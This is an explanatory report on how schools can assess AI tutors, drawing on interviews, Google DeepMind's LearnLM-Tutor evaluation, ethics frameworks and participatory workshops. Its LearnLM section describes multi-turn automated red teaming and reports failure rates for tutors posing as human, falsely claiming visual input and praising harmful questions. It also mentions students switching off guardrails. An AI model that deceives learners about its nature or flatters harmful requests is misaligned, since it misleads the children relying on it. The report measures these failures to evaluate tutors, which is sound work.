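Which benefits and harms are mapped depends on who does the mapping. Harvey and colleagues, who conducted interviews between November 2023 and February 2024, sorted harms by what an evaluator would have to observe to measure them. Technical harms, such as toxic or biased text, privacy violations and hallucinations (fluent but false statements), are visible in the model's output. Academic dishonesty is an interaction harm because it depends on what a student does with the output. Broader harms, which also involve the school system, are less learning, weaker social development, more work and less autonomy for teachers, and greater inequality.

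The providers focused mostly on technical harms, using toxicity detectors, filters for personal information and human moderators. Five of the six also raised damage to learning without prompting, but they had no agreed way to measure it and relied mostly on user feedback. None of them raised the other four broader harms. Of the 23 educators, 17 mentioned the time they spent researching and vetting AI tools, and 15 mentioned damage to learning.

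Many educators felt they could deal with false or biased output by checking material before the class saw it or turning a mistake into a lesson. This only works if a teacher is there, so an assessor should treat the same hallucination as a more serious risk in a homework tutor than in one used in supervised lessons. Two educators also feared that a child might tell a chatbot about abuse instead of telling an adult who could help. A filter for personal data would not solve this privacy concern. An evaluator would also miss the harm by only checking the chatbot's replies for errors, because it comes from the child not talking to a teacher.

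The finding that educators worry most about broader harms is less firm than it sounds. The interviewers asked everyone about technical harms and cheating and recorded each person's level of concern, but discussed most broader harms only with people who brought them up. Seventeen educators mentioned workload and 11 expressed higher concern about hallucinations, but these counts don't show which problem worried educators more. The sample was also small and far from random. Twenty-seven of the 29 interviewees worked in the United States, the researchers recruited the first participants through their own networks and educator mailing lists, and 14 of the 23 educators already had a positive opinion of language models. The six providers all worked on well-known products.

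The researchers stopped interviewing once five people in a row had raised no new harm. The 18th educator was the first to mention toxic or biased content unprompted, although every provider was working on it. A school that asks a few staff an open question will probably miss some harms too, so it should follow up with a prepared list.

Harvey and her co-authors argue that better design cannot fix every harm. Neither group described a way to reduce the extra workload, or the inequality between districts that can afford these tools and those that can't. These harms start with a budget or a purchasing decision, so a supplier cannot prevent them by improving its software. The researchers want regulators to publish independent reviews, so that teachers don't each have to vet every product. They also want school leaders to involve teachers in purchasing and not to penalise those who decline to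 use a tool.

### How Google DeepMind assessed LearnLM-Tutor

Google DeepMind's 2024 assessment of LearnLM-Tutor is out of date as a guide to what models can do, but it remains a detailed example of a developer turning a map into tests. Jurenka and colleagues drew the benefits and risks from earlier research and from workshops with learners and educators. The expected benefits included explanations suited to what a learner already knows, directions to the relevant part of a course, and a place to ask questions that a learner would be embarrassed to put to a teacher. The team grouped the risks into four families:

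- bad outputs, such as false statements or teaching pitched at the wrong level
- changes in learners' behaviour, such as loss of autonomy or emotional dependence
- loss of privacy, including software that infers or monitors emotions
- harm to teachers and the education system.

An AI tutor that is always available and patient may help a shy pupil ask a question, or it may gradually replace the people she would have asked. Both effects start from the tutor's availability and patience, so a change that weakens one could well weaken the other. An assessor should therefore map the two causal chains together.

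The team then wrote policies on how the tutor should behave, covering issues such as posing as human, medical and financial advice, political neutrality, and uneven teaching quality. The tutor also had to attribute opinions in the course material to their source, for example by giving the time at which a lecturer expressed them, rather than repeating them as fact.

Testers tried to make the tutor break the policies, a practice known as red teaming. They wrote some attacks by hand and generated others with software. The software turned the tutor's replies into new learner questions, kept the conversations with the worst violations and repeated the process, so it could find failures that appeared only after several turns. To track particular problems, the team collected prompts likely to provoke them and had another language model judge the replies. The team then trained the tutor on examples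 of better behaviour and tested it again.

The failure rates for five successive versions were:

| Failure | Version 0 | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poses as a human | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Claims to be able to see | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Praises a harmful question | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Claims to have made the lesson | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

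Early versions of the tutor sometimes praised a learner for asking a harmful question before declining to answer it. This was a side effect of training the tutor to teach, because its training conversations included warm responses to learners' questions, meant to encourage more of them. Standard safety tests of the underlying model could not have revealed this problem. The false claims to have visual input more than doubled before they disappeared, which is a good reason to repeat every test whenever a supplier changes the model.

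These rates come from prompts chosen to cause trouble, so 0.62 does not mean that the first version posed as human in 62% of ordinary conversations. They also cover only the start of the sequence that worried the team, in which a tutor seems human, a learner becomes attached to it, and the learner then relies on it too much. Reaching 0.00 on the first row is worthwhile, but a lonely pupil could still become attached to a chatbot that never claims to be a person.

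Google DeepMind released the tutor in stages, including a restricted beta, and monitored its performance and users' feedback. Reviewers considered the test results before each launch. The company's research ethics committee carried out a separate impact assessment for a study with students in Arizona State University's online Study Hall programme. The team also warned against using the tutor in other products without a new analysis of the harms specific to those products.

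The fourth family of risks received much less scrutiny. It included cheating, greater inequality, the loss of human contact, the replacement of teachers, and distraction from a worldwide shortage of 69 million teachers. Jurenka and her co-authors give no failure rates or other measurements for these risks, and instead point to collaborations with educators and training programmes such as Generative AI for Educators.

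This is partly because the method doesn't suit such risks. No set of prompts can reveal whether a head teacher will leave a post unfilled because the pupils have an AI tutor. Somebody could still compare vacancies, or the hours pupils spend with a teacher, in schools with and without the tool. A school district is much better placed to do this than a developer.

### Newer taxonomies and incident records

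Taxonomies from 2025 and 2026 divide the harms, especially those to learning, into more detailed categories. Harvey and her co-authors list inhibited learning as a single harm, but *SafeTutors* has 11 categories and 48 narrower risks, nearly all of them about how a tutor teaches. These risks include the illusion of fluency, when a learner mistakes a smooth explanation for her own understanding, and dependence on the tutor to confirm that an answer is right.

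The finer categories matter because one kind of failure can become less common while another becomes more common. In the tests by Hazra and colleagues, the rate of misleading or false information fell from 60.5% in single replies to 11.9% in longer conversations, while the rate of failures in a category covering excessive trust, dependence and emotional attachment rose from 17.7% to 77.8%. A school that checked only factual accuracy would have concluded that the tutors did better in longer conversations. Bigger models were not reliably safer either. In single replies, the largest model in one family had a lower harm rate than the smallest in 17 of 33 combinations of subject and category, and a higher rate in 14.

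Bernstein and colleagues also record how good the evidence is. They sort harms into six categories: cognition, metacognition (planning and monitoring one's own work), cheating and assessment, equity, social life, and practical burdens on teaching. Most of the papers that discussed cheating argued that it was a problem without measuring it. Only 19 of the 224 papers mentioned social harms, perhaps because these are rare or hard to study. A map should therefore record the strength of the evidence for each step separately from the severity of the harm.

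Incident records show what has already gone wrong. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children and any kind of AI. It attributes 779 mainly to how people or organisations deployed, designed or governed the system, 297 to misuse, 196 to technical model failures and 59 to data handling. The researchers treat this breakdown as provisional because coders agreed only moderately about the type of failure. But only a very large error would make technical failures the main cause.

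In Almendralejo, Spain, students used an app to make fake nude images of female classmates. The girls had never used the app, so a map of harms limited to the app's users would have left them out. At a high school near Baltimore, a weapons detector flagged a bag of chips as a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The software made an ordinary error, but nobody had to confirm the alarm before the police responded.

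Neither system was an AI tutor, and incident records are a poor guide to the slow harms that a tutor might cause. Jiao and colleagues point out that public reports tend to cover sudden, visible events. Their coding scheme includes increased workload, but they assigned none of the 1,331 incidents to it. This is partly because they included only cases that affected children and gave each case one code for individual harm. Newspapers are also unlikely to report that a pupil practised 15% less algebra. Incident records are more useful for identifying rare and severe harms, which a school might never encounter in a small pilot.

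The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, has tried to weigh the overall benefits and risks of generative AI in children's education through what it calls a premortem, an attempt to identify failures before they happen. *A new direction for students in an AI world* draws on more than 500 people in 50 countries and over 400 studies. It concludes that the risks currently overshadow the benefits, largely because the risks undermine the development that children need in order to benefit at all. In a review described in the National Education Policy Center's *Cautionary Brookings Report Attempts to Weigh Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI* (2026), William Penuel values the study's breadth but criticises it for not weighing evidence systematically by quality or type. An overall judgement is difficult to interpret if the evidence for one harm comes from a randomised trial and the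 evidence for another comes from an interview.

An overall verdict also hides what each group of learners would have without AI. GBH's *The risks of AI in schools outweigh the benefits, report says* (2026) describes one of the benefits in the Brookings study, a programme for Afghan girls, whom the Taliban bars from education beyond primary school. The programme uses AI to turn the Afghan curriculum into lessons in Dari, Pashto and English, and delivers them over WhatsApp. An AI tutor that gave away too many answers might still be better for these girls than no lessons, but it could set back a pupil who already has a good teacher and does her own homework.

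## Using ethics frameworks to set the criteria

Besides a map of effects, an assessment needs criteria for deciding which effects matter most. Suppose an AI tutor raises maths scores, saves teachers an hour a week, stores everything pupils type and keeps it for five years, and helps richer pupils most. People who agree on all of this could still disagree about buying it. An ethics framework is a published set of principles, often with questions to answer, that helps a school decide in advance which effects count, whose gains and losses matter, and what is unacceptable whatever the gain.

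European law already contains one limit of the last kind, though most principles are much less definite. As Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission* points out, the law bans emotion recognition in education except for medical or safety reasons. An AI tutor that used a webcam to detect boredom would therefore be banned, however much it helped students learn.

### Who the frameworks are for

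Some frameworks are for people who buy software. The Institute for Ethical AI in Education's *The Ethical Framework for AI in Education*, published in Britain in 2021, has nine objectives and 33 criteria, each with a question and a stage at which to ask it. For example, before buying, a school should name its educational goal and decide how to measure the software's impact. Thirteen of the criteria depend on information or assurances from the supplier.

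UNICEF's *EdTech for Good Framework* (2026) is also useful to buyers and is more detailed. Evaluators look at the organisation behind a product, what the product is meant to do, and whether it is suitable for responsible use. Each guiding question comes with indicators of what the evidence should show, and with examples of basic, intermediate and advanced evidence. Thirty-eight of the questions relate to AI. Evaluators have used the framework on more than 1,000 products since 2024.

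The European Commission's *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence and data in teaching* (2026) are mainly for teachers and school leaders. They are non-binding and offer questions and scenarios for staff to discuss in meetings. Their main considerations are human dignity, fairness, trustworthiness, academic integrity and justified choice.

Other guidance is written for governments, and sometimes companies, so schools can use less of it directly. UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, called on governments in 2023 to regulate generative AI and set a minimum age of 13 for its use in classrooms. UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children*, now in its third version, derives ten requirements from the Convention on the Rights of the Child. The latest version also covers child labour in the AI supply chain and the environmental effects of AI, so it includes harm to children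 who never use the tutor.

In September 2026, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, adopted a recommendation to its 46 member states on AI literacy. According to the summary in its *Artificial Intelligence Literacy for Democratic Societies* (2026), claims that an AI system is safe or effective must rest on independent scientific evidence, and people must be able to contest decisions made with AI. The organisation's proposal for a legal instrument on AI in education is still to come.

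Researchers on AI in education have also tried to write principles for their own field. For *Ethics of AI in Education*, Holmes, Porayska-Pomsta and colleagues (2021) sent ten open questions to 60 leading researchers in the field, and 17 replied. Only one flatly rejected the suggestion that the field pays too little attention to ethics. Several admitted that they had no training in ethics. Seven of the respondents also co-wrote the paper, and people who care about ethics were presumably more likely to reply, so the survey is more useful for its arguments than as a measure of opinion in the field. The paper ends with a rough draft of a framework, drawn as three overlapping circles for data, computation and education, with a question mark in the middle for problems that nobody has identified yet.

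Nguyen, Ngo and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical principles for artificial intelligence in education*, looked for a consensus among six documents from UNESCO, the OECD and European institutions. They grouped 39 recurring ideas into seven principles:

- governance and stewardship
- transparency and accountability
- sustainability and proportionality
- privacy
- security and safety
- inclusiveness
- human-centred AI.

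An ethics framework whose principles are only a sentence or two long is a good check that a school hasn't forgotten a whole area. It is less helpful for choosing between two AI tutors, because any supplier could agree with principles that brief.

### From a principle to a threshold

To use a principle, an assessor has to turn it into a question with a measurable answer, then decide which answer is good enough. The first row below follows the Institute's wording, and the rest is an example of what a school might write.

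| | Learner autonomy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | AI should increase learners' control over their learning | AI should promote equity between groups and not discriminate |
| Question | Can pupils manage alone at least as well as pupils who never had the tutor? | Does any group lose, and does the gap between groups grow? |
| Indicator | Difference on an unaided test | Unaided scores for each group, with and without the tutor |
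| Threshold | No loss of more than 0.10 standard deviations | No group loses, and the gap grows by no more than two marks |

Moving from the first row to the second already involves a choice. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish the ability to form your own wishes and motives from the freedom to act on them without outside restriction. An AI tutor can increase one kind of autonomy while reducing the other. When students switch off a tutor's guardrails to see full solutions, they gain control over their homework but may be less able to solve problems alone in an exam. The researchers suggest letting learners negotiate the type and frequency of help. A school could apply this by letting pupils choose between a hint, a new explanation and a worked example of a different problem.

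The Institute for Ethical AI in Education has four criteria for autonomy. Suppliers should confirm that they did not design the product to coerce learners or encourage addiction, and that evidence supports any attempt to influence learners' behaviour. Schools should not punish a pupil for something that software merely predicts. These criteria are sensible, but an AI tutor could meet all four and still leave pupils less able to solve an equation without it. The example therefore uses an unaided test.

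The threshold of 0.10 is a judgement, and a school could defend a stricter or looser one. The school also needs a rule for handling uncertainty. A cautious rule is to pass the tutor only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies above −0.10. With 100 pupils in each group, the interval extends about 0.28 either side of the estimate, so even if the two groups scored the same, the school could not rule out a loss of about 0.28.

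If the tutor has no effect, a trial that assigns pupils individually needs about 1,570 pupils per group for an 80% chance of passing. Adjusting for earlier scores might halve that number. A single school will therefore usually have to rely on somebody else's trial. It should allow for a verdict of "not shown" as well as pass and fail, and decide beforehand what it will do in that case. Otherwise, people can easily mistake a finding of no significant harm for proof that the tutor is harmless.

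Fairness needs an even more careful definition, because different concerns about it lead to different tests. Vincent Aleven, a researcher surveyed by Holmes and colleagues, pointed out that the same teaching will produce different results for pupils who are well prepared and those who are not, and asked whether this makes the teaching unethical. Beverly Woolf, another respondent, said that ideally every student would reach the same level of mastery, even if some had to work longer. Kenneth Holstein worried about groups for whom ordinary lessons would have worked better.

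Here are invented average marks for two tutors in a school where a quarter of pupils get free school meals:

| | Pupils on free school meals | Other pupils | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tutor | 48 | 60 | 12 |
| Tutor A | 50 | 66 | 16 |
| Tutor B | 51 | 59 | 8 |

Tutor A raises the school's average by five marks and every group gains, but the gap widens. Tutor B narrows the gap, partly because the other pupils do slightly worse, and leaves the average unchanged. A school that cares only about the gap would choose B, while one that only wants to avoid harming any group would choose A. Both fail under the example thresholds, though the school might get A to pass by giving the pupils who gain least more supervised time with it.

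If a quarter of pupils are on free school meals, a trial needs over five times as many pupils to detect a change in the gap between them and other pupils as to detect an average effect of the same size. Many trials will therefore be too small to show whether a tutor widens the gap.

UNICEF suggests scoring the evidence for each guiding question as 0 (not evidenced), 0.5 (partially evidenced) or 1 (sufficiently evidenced). An evaluator can add up to half a point each for evidence that is specific, concrete, current, credible and suited to the product's maturity and context. This helps evaluators assess a supplier's paperwork, but it measures how well the supplier supports its claims, not how much pupils benefit, so a supplier with excellent evidence of a tiny gain could score highly.

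Adding up the scores can also hide a serious failure. A product that scores 1 on 19 questions and 0 on child safeguarding would get 95%. UNICEF therefore lets evaluators name knock-out criteria, which disqualify a product however well it does elsewhere. Its examples include clear disclosure of any AI and, for products that children use, a safeguarding policy. A school that applies the framework has to write its own list of non-negotiable requirements.

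### When principles conflict

Personalisation conflicts with privacy because an AI tutor needs information about a pupil to adapt to her. A tutor might record every wrong answer and the timing of every keystroke, and use the webcam to guess when she is frustrated. Its supplier might say that all three help it choose the next exercise.

The Institute for Ethical AI in Education treats privacy as a balance between protecting data and using it for worthwhile educational goals. A buyer following its criteria must obey the law and explain how anything resembling surveillance benefits learners, "either directly or indirectly". Because indirect benefits are a broad category, such a buyer would probably accept the record of wrong answers, and might accept the keystrokes if the supplier could plausibly explain how collecting them helps learners. But if the school assessed pupils continuously, it would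 also have to give them spaces where nobody was assessing them.

For Nguyen and colleagues, the answer depends on well-informed consent, so a pupil could refuse the keystroke log even if it would help her. They acknowledge, though, that providers mostly assume users have consented because they are using the tool. Holmes and colleagues list genuine consent from schoolchildren as an open question, and it is hard to see how a 12-year-old can freely refuse tutoring software that her teacher uses to set homework. Consent means little unless the school offers an equally good way to do the work without the recording.

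The two papers also differ over who should control the records afterwards. Jesus Boticario, another survey respondent, thought students alone should control their data and nobody should use it except to support their learning. Under this rule, a supplier could not use the transcripts to improve its next model, even if future pupils would benefit. Nguyen and his co-authors think schools and universities also have a plausible claim, since pupils produce the data within a system the institution provides.

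The rights-based frameworks allow fewer trade-offs. An evaluator using UNICEF's framework can make data protection a knock-out criterion and reject the tutor before considering how much it teaches. The Council of Europe's principle on evidence would require independent support for the supplier's claim that the extra data improves learning. In 2000, Robert Aiken and Richard Epstein proposed an even stricter rule, that AI in education should not diminish a student in any fundamental dimension of being human, whether intellectual, social or physical. Taken literally, this rule would not allow any gain in algebra to compensate for a loss of contact with classmates, and it would probably rule out much ordinary homework too.

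A school can go through the data item by item. The webcam is ruled out, so nobody needs to estimate its benefits. The tutor can hardly choose a suitable exercise without a record of wrong answers, but the school can require the supplier to delete that record at the end of the year. It is less clear whether the tutor needs the keystroke log, so the supplier can test this by running the tutor with and without it. If pupils learn about as much either way, the supplier has no educational reason to collect the log.

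Another conflict is between accuracy and explanation. The Institute for Ethical AI in Education wants suppliers to disclose where they sacrificed one for the other. Mutlu Cukurova, also in the 2021 survey, suggested that teachers might prefer a less accurate system whose decisions they can follow. This seems reasonable when a teacher will act on the output, for example by moving a pupil to a lower set, because following the decision lets her notice a mistake and overrule it. Explanation matters less when the tutor is only choosing between two similar fractions problems.

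### Are the frameworks any use?

Critics often complain that ethical principles are too vague for any product to fail. Some of the researchers surveyed by Holmes and colleagues shared this worry. Of the sixteen who answered a question about whether a leading journal should require an ethics statement with every article, only two disagreed, mainly because nobody had yet defined the ethics of the field well enough. Janice Gobert supported the idea but was "totally unsure" how to stop it becoming a tick-box exercise. Indicators and thresholds are the best way to make principles less vague, but they only work if somebody can fail a product. UNICEF says its framework is not a pass/fail certification system, so the buyer has to make that decision.

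Critics also object that nobody enforces the principles. Aiken and Epstein's guidelines were two decades old when Holmes and colleagues reported that the field had not widely adopted them. The Institute for Ethical AI in Education hoped to enforce its own framework through the market, since suppliers that could not provide the required information would lose sales. Large buyers can apply this pressure. Nord Anglia Education, which then ran 73 schools and helped to fund the Institute, promised to make the framework central to its purchasing. A primary school buying 200 licences has much less leverage, though it can write its criteria into the contract or buy jointly with other schools.

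Weak enforcement also makes it easier for companies to use ethics as publicity, known as ethics washing. The Institute's other corporate funders, McGraw Hill, Microsoft and Pearson, all sell products to schools, and the published framework includes promotional pages from them. These ties don't make the framework's 33 criteria wrong, and many of them are demanding. But none covers whether a textbook or an extra teaching assistant would do the job better, so a school should add that question itself.

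One objection is that frameworks concentrate on data and bias and neglect teaching. Nine of the 17 researchers directly named data when asked for the most important ethical issues. Far fewer raised problems specific to education, such as the purpose of learning or the quality of the teaching method, even though one of the survey questions included the statement that people often ignore the ethics of education. Coding by Nguyen and colleagues shows a similar pattern in six international documents. All six covered data privacy and fairness, but only three covered learner agency and two covered the role of the teacher.

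An AI tutor could store no personal data and work equally well in every language, yet drill pupils in procedures they don't understand. It would do well on privacy and bias while teaching badly. This is less of a problem for frameworks that start from education. The Institute's longest list of criteria concerns educational goals, and 10 of the 24 AI-related questions in UNICEF's layer on responsible use concern learning design or educational impact. But a framework can only prompt a school to examine the teaching. Someone who knows the subject still has to judge whether, for example, the tutor explains negative numbers well.

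### Should schools pause adoption?

If principles are vague and enforcement is weak, schools could wait before adopting AI. In *Time for a Pause*, a 2024 brief for the National Education Policy Center, Ben Williamson, Alex Molnar and Faith Boninger urged school leaders to stop adopting AI applications until policymakers had understood the technology and put effective oversight in place. They argued that earlier digital products in schools had already obscured how decisions were made and allowed companies to exploit pupils' data, and that adopting opaque, unproven AI systems without public oversight would probably make these problems worse.

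The argument against a pause starts with the pupils who would miss out. Holmes and colleagues argued three years earlier that the "ethical cost of inaction" must be weighed against the risks of innovation. For the Afghan girls who get their lessons over WhatsApp, waiting could mean a year without school.

Whether waiting is better than adopting an AI tutor now depends on how likely the tutor is to do harm, and how much. Suppose a school thinks a tutor is equally likely to raise unaided scores by 0.08 standard deviations or lower them by 0.20. The expected effect on this year's pupils is 0.5 × 0.08 − 0.5 × 0.20 = −0.06, so waiting is better. If the possible loss is only 0.05, the expected effect is +0.015, so waiting would forgo a small expected gain. Waiting is also worth more if somebody runs a trial in the meantime, because otherwise the school will face the same uncertainty next year.

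This calculation leaves out much of what concerns Williamson and his co-authors. They think unregulated AI in schools threatens democracy and individual freedom, and a good test result would not resolve that concern. Someone who believes a public authority must approve a technology before schools can require children to use it will support a pause even if the tutor works.

A pause on buying would not stop pupils using chatbots at home. This is a strong reason not to assume that a pause keeps AI out of children's education, but a weaker reason to buy a particular tutor, since pupils may well use chatbots even if they have the tutor.

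A pause until the rules are complete could also last longer than a pupil who is now 14 will be in school. According to the Council of Europe's *First Meeting of the Committee of Experts on AI and Education* (2026), the committee's mandate runs through 2027, and its tasks include the proposal for a legal instrument and a framework for evaluating educational technology. Governments would then need time to act on both.

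It is also unclear whether a pause should cover research. A conference summary from the Council of Europe (2025) states that education should not be "a testing ground for algorithms". But a school that gives every pupil an untested AI tutor is also running an experiment, without a control group and usually without asking the parents. A small trial with consent, a fixed end date and a rule for stopping early exposes fewer pupils, and the school learns more from it.

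Pausing school-wide adoption while still allowing such trials seems easier to defend than a complete halt or a general rollout. Maryland's provost did roughly this. A school that does the same should write down what would end the pause, such as a trial with similar pupils that meets the school's thresholds, so that it does not drift into adoption or wait indefinitely.

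## Running workshops with learners and educators

A school that writes its own thresholds has to decide whose concerns they reflect. If only senior staff and the supplier take part, the criteria will mostly cover what those groups already think about. A participatory workshop is a structured session in which the people affected by a tool help to identify needs, harms and design choices. For an AI tutor, those people are pupils, teachers and parents, and perhaps the teaching assistants who will supervise its use.

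Google DeepMind held two workshops in Britain for LearnLM-Tutor, one with 60 learners and one with 34 educators. Jurenka and colleagues describe them in enough detail for a school to copy most of the method.

### Whom to invite

The learners were mostly university students, and the educators were mostly secondary school teachers of science, technology, engineering and maths. Jurenka and her co-authors chose them for practical reasons and acknowledge that people in other countries may see AI differently. Views may also differ within a single school. School worked fairly well for university students, so they may not speak for pupils who are struggling. English teachers may have more to say than physics teachers about software that writes essays.

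An open invitation attracts people with strong opinions and free time. Behmanush, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Safe and Accountable GenAI as a Learning Companion*, recruited more carefully for a study with women in Afghanistan. They circulated a survey through a coding school and personal referrals and received 143 responses. They then held four introductory sessions and chose 20 participants at random from the respondents who had attended. Each participant received €20, and those with poor connections also got mobile data. Random selection stopped the researchers from picking women they expected to agree with them, but it could not make the group typical of Afghan women, since everyone had volunteered and 14 of the 20 had a background in computer science.

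Random selection can also miss small groups. If one pupil in 50 uses a screen reader, a random group of 20 has a two-thirds chance of including none of them. An assessor should invite these pupils deliberately and ask what they need to take part. These needs can extend to punctuation. Children's Parliament, a Scottish charity, writes "A.I." with full stops in *Exploring Children's Rights and A.I* (2026) because screen readers have trouble with "AI".

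Google DeepMind divided its participants into groups of five to eight. Behmanush and her co-authors preferred groups of four, with two facilitators, in sessions of about three hours. An hour's discussion gives each person at most seven and a half minutes in a group of eight, or 15 minutes in a group of four. Smaller groups therefore suit quiet participants better, but they need more facilitators.

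### Real experience first, then an imagined learner

The LearnLM groups started with a grounding exercise in which people described their education, what they found difficult and how they already used generative AI. This is a better start than asking what people think of AI tutors, because a pupil who describes what she did the last time she got stuck on her homework also tells the assessor what the tutor would replace.

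The groups then imagined a learner with several difficulties and worked out how AI and social circumstances could ease or worsen those difficulties. A school might invent a 14-year-old who shares a laptop with two brothers, is behind in maths and has a test on Friday. Participants could follow her through the week and ask what she does when a hint from the AI makes no sense, or who notices if she stops asking her teacher for help. Using an invented pupil also lets people describe a problem without admitting that it is theirs.

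Google DeepMind wanted participants to feel free to oppose AI in education altogether, but the appendix to its paper says the later discussion was about how AI could "revolutionise" education. A group that starts from that premise is unlikely to propose a solution without AI, such as hiring another maths teacher, so an assessor should ask every group for at least one.

People also imagine a tool better once they have used something like it. In *Designing AI Peers for Collaborative Mathematical Problem Solving with Middle School Students* (2026), pupils solved maths problems together, first without AI and then with an AI classmate, before designing one of their own. Behmanush and her co-authors had the women in their study describe their own needs first, so that the researchers' ideas would not influence their answers. They then showed the women four comic-strip storyboards of possible learning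 companions and asked what to keep, remove or change. A school should likewise save the supplier's demonstration until participants have described their needs.

### What the LearnLM groups wanted and feared

Learners in the LearnLM workshops struggled to manage their time, felt overloaded with information and lost motivation when material seemed irrelevant. Educators struggled to give students individual attention and feedback. Both groups valued personal tutoring, whether by a human or an AI, and both saw immediate uses for generative AI in writing practice questions, summarising and criticising ideas. They also found that both human and AI tutors often didn't know the details of a particular syllabus or exam board.

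Learners and educators differed most over the faults of current tools. Many learners used generative AI heavily, knew its limitations and were happy to work around them. They felt more comfortable asking an AI tutor for clarification than a human one, because they expected less judgement. Educators worried about false statements, cheating and long replies that ignored the student's level. They also feared that learners would become dependent on AI and lose their autonomy. But educators did not feel threatened by AI themselves, and hoped it would give them more time with students and up-to-date information on their progress.

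Both kinds of confidence need checking. A university student may know enough to spot a wrong answer and work around it, but a 12-year-old learning about negative numbers for the first time probably doesn't. Maths and physics teachers are in short supply, so they have less reason than most to fear for their jobs. The published summary mentions no worry about extra work, although most of the educators Harvey and colleagues interviewed raised the time they spent vetting AI tools. Perhaps teachers talk less about everyday problems, such as forgotten passwords, when a developer has invited them to imagine the future.

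### From notes to the map of effects

Participants in the LearnLM workshops wrote their ideas on worksheets, and the groups then shared their main themes with the whole room. Two researchers independently attached short labels, or codes, to passages in the notes, then met to compare their codes and combine them into themes. Worksheets take little effort to analyse, but the person filling one in decides which of the group's views are recorded. Behmanush and her co-authors instead recorded about eight hours of discussion, which they transcribed and translated.

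Their study shows how coding works. Some women wanted a button to delete everything quickly, some wanted to use the tool without registering, and others wanted an ID that did not reveal who they were. The researchers first coded these requests separately, then grouped them under privacy, security and anonymity. They therefore recommended that the tool leave as little trace as possible and let the learner control what remains.

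Two coders then applied the final list of codes to all the material. The researchers measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Their kappa was 0.72. Two coders would get this figure if they agreed on 86% of passages when chance alone would produce 50%, since (0.86 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.72. A high kappa means that the coders interpreted the material similarly, but it isn't evidence that the participants were right.

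The assessor can then turn each theme into a chain of steps that somebody can check, as in these examples:

| What participants said | Possible chain | What to observe |
|---|---|---|
| AI tutors write too much | Pupils skim a long reply and miss the hint | Whether a pupil's next attempt uses the hint |
| Asking an AI feels less embarrassing | Shy pupils ask more questions, or stop asking their teachers | Questions to the tutor and to teachers, before and after |
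| A relative might read the conversation | Pupils avoid the tutor or get into trouble at home | What remains on a shared device after the pupil logs out |

A harm can go on the map even if only one person mentioned it. Participants should see the finished map, because they are most likely to notice if a coder has misunderstood them.

### Interviews, a simulated tutor and one teacher's classroom

In a Wizard-of-Oz session, researchers pose as the AI and type its replies. This lets them watch learners get stuck and ask for help with real work before anyone has built the software, whereas people in a workshop only talk about getting stuck. For LearnLM-Tutor, members of the research team played the AI tutor for three adults who were taking an online course to learn the programming language Python.

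The three learners, all self-motivated adults, said in sessions and interviews that explanations skipped steps and that existing tools pointed out errors without showing how to diagnose them. They wanted short messages, small steps and frequent checks of what they knew. They did not want the tutor to give too much away, because they were proud of doing things themselves. Their views are a poor guide to what a reluctant Year 9 class would need. The researcher typing the tutor's replies may also well have understood confused questions better than the eventual product will.

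The team also interviewed six teachers and academics who specialised in AI and learning. Individual interviews give experts time to explain why a teaching technique works, without having to agree with colleagues. These interviews produced principles such as asking questions to find misunderstandings and checking in with learners who are struggling. A further list, for AI tutors only, included not claiming to be human or to have a body. The team later followed up on the last point by measuring how often successive versions of its AI tutor posed as human or claimed to be able to see.

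The third method started with a single teacher, Daniel Shiffman, who teaches programming at New York University and on YouTube. Google built a chatbot called ShiffBot with him. The team interviewed him and his students and observed his classes. They learned that the chatbot needed to see the student's code and error messages, work inside the editor Shiffman already used, and direct students to the relevant part of his videos. A group of 34 teachers would be unlikely to discuss any one teacher's lessons in this much detail. But few teachers have a large library of their own videos, so the method can also produce a tool that suits only one person. The LearnLM team adopted ShiffBot's guiding principles without trying to copy Shiffman's personality or teaching style.

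### Children, parents and learners in other countries

Workshops with younger children have raised concerns that the LearnLM summary does not mention. For the Alan Turing Institute's *Understanding the Impacts of Generative AI Use on Children* (2025), 40 Scottish children aged 9 to 11 took part in three days of workshops. They were very worried about the environmental effects of generative AI, and this worry strongly influenced how they felt about the technology.

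The institute also surveyed 780 British children aged 8 to 12, their parents, and 1,001 teachers. In the surveys, people with more experience of generative AI tended to like it more, but in the workshops many children liked it less after trying it. Children of colour were often frustrated or upset when the tools failed to produce images that looked like them. Both results can be true, because people who dislike a tool tend to stop using it and never become experienced users. An assessor who had only the survey might conclude that children who dislike the tools would come to like them with more use.

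The evidence on children with additional learning needs is more hopeful, but mixed. In the workshops, they seemed to particularly enjoy the tools. Among the surveyed children who used generative AI, 53% of those with additional needs said they always used it to express thoughts they couldn't easily communicate themselves, compared with 20% of the others. They were also more likely to use it for company (37% against 22%). These percentages are based on small numbers, since only about 170 of the surveyed children had used generative AI. Children in the separate Children's Parliament project warned that AI might not understand neurodivergent pupils and how they learn. A school could take both views into account by asking disabled pupils to test the tutor it plans to buy.

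Parents and teachers can also disagree about how serious a harm is. Only 41% of the parents surveyed were concerned about cheating, but of the teachers who knew that their pupils used generative AI for schoolwork, 57% said pupils were handing in its work as their own. In sessions held for the British Department for Education's *Research on public attitudes towards the use of AI in education*, parents and pupils agreed that people should oversee AI and that families should have enough information to decide how schools use pupils' data. But their trust rose and fell as they heard new information and other people's opinions, so an assessor should ask for views before and after the discussion. The workshops with Hawaiian primary teachers in *Whose Knowledge Counts* (2026) ended with a short survey, which also lets people write what they did not want to say aloud.

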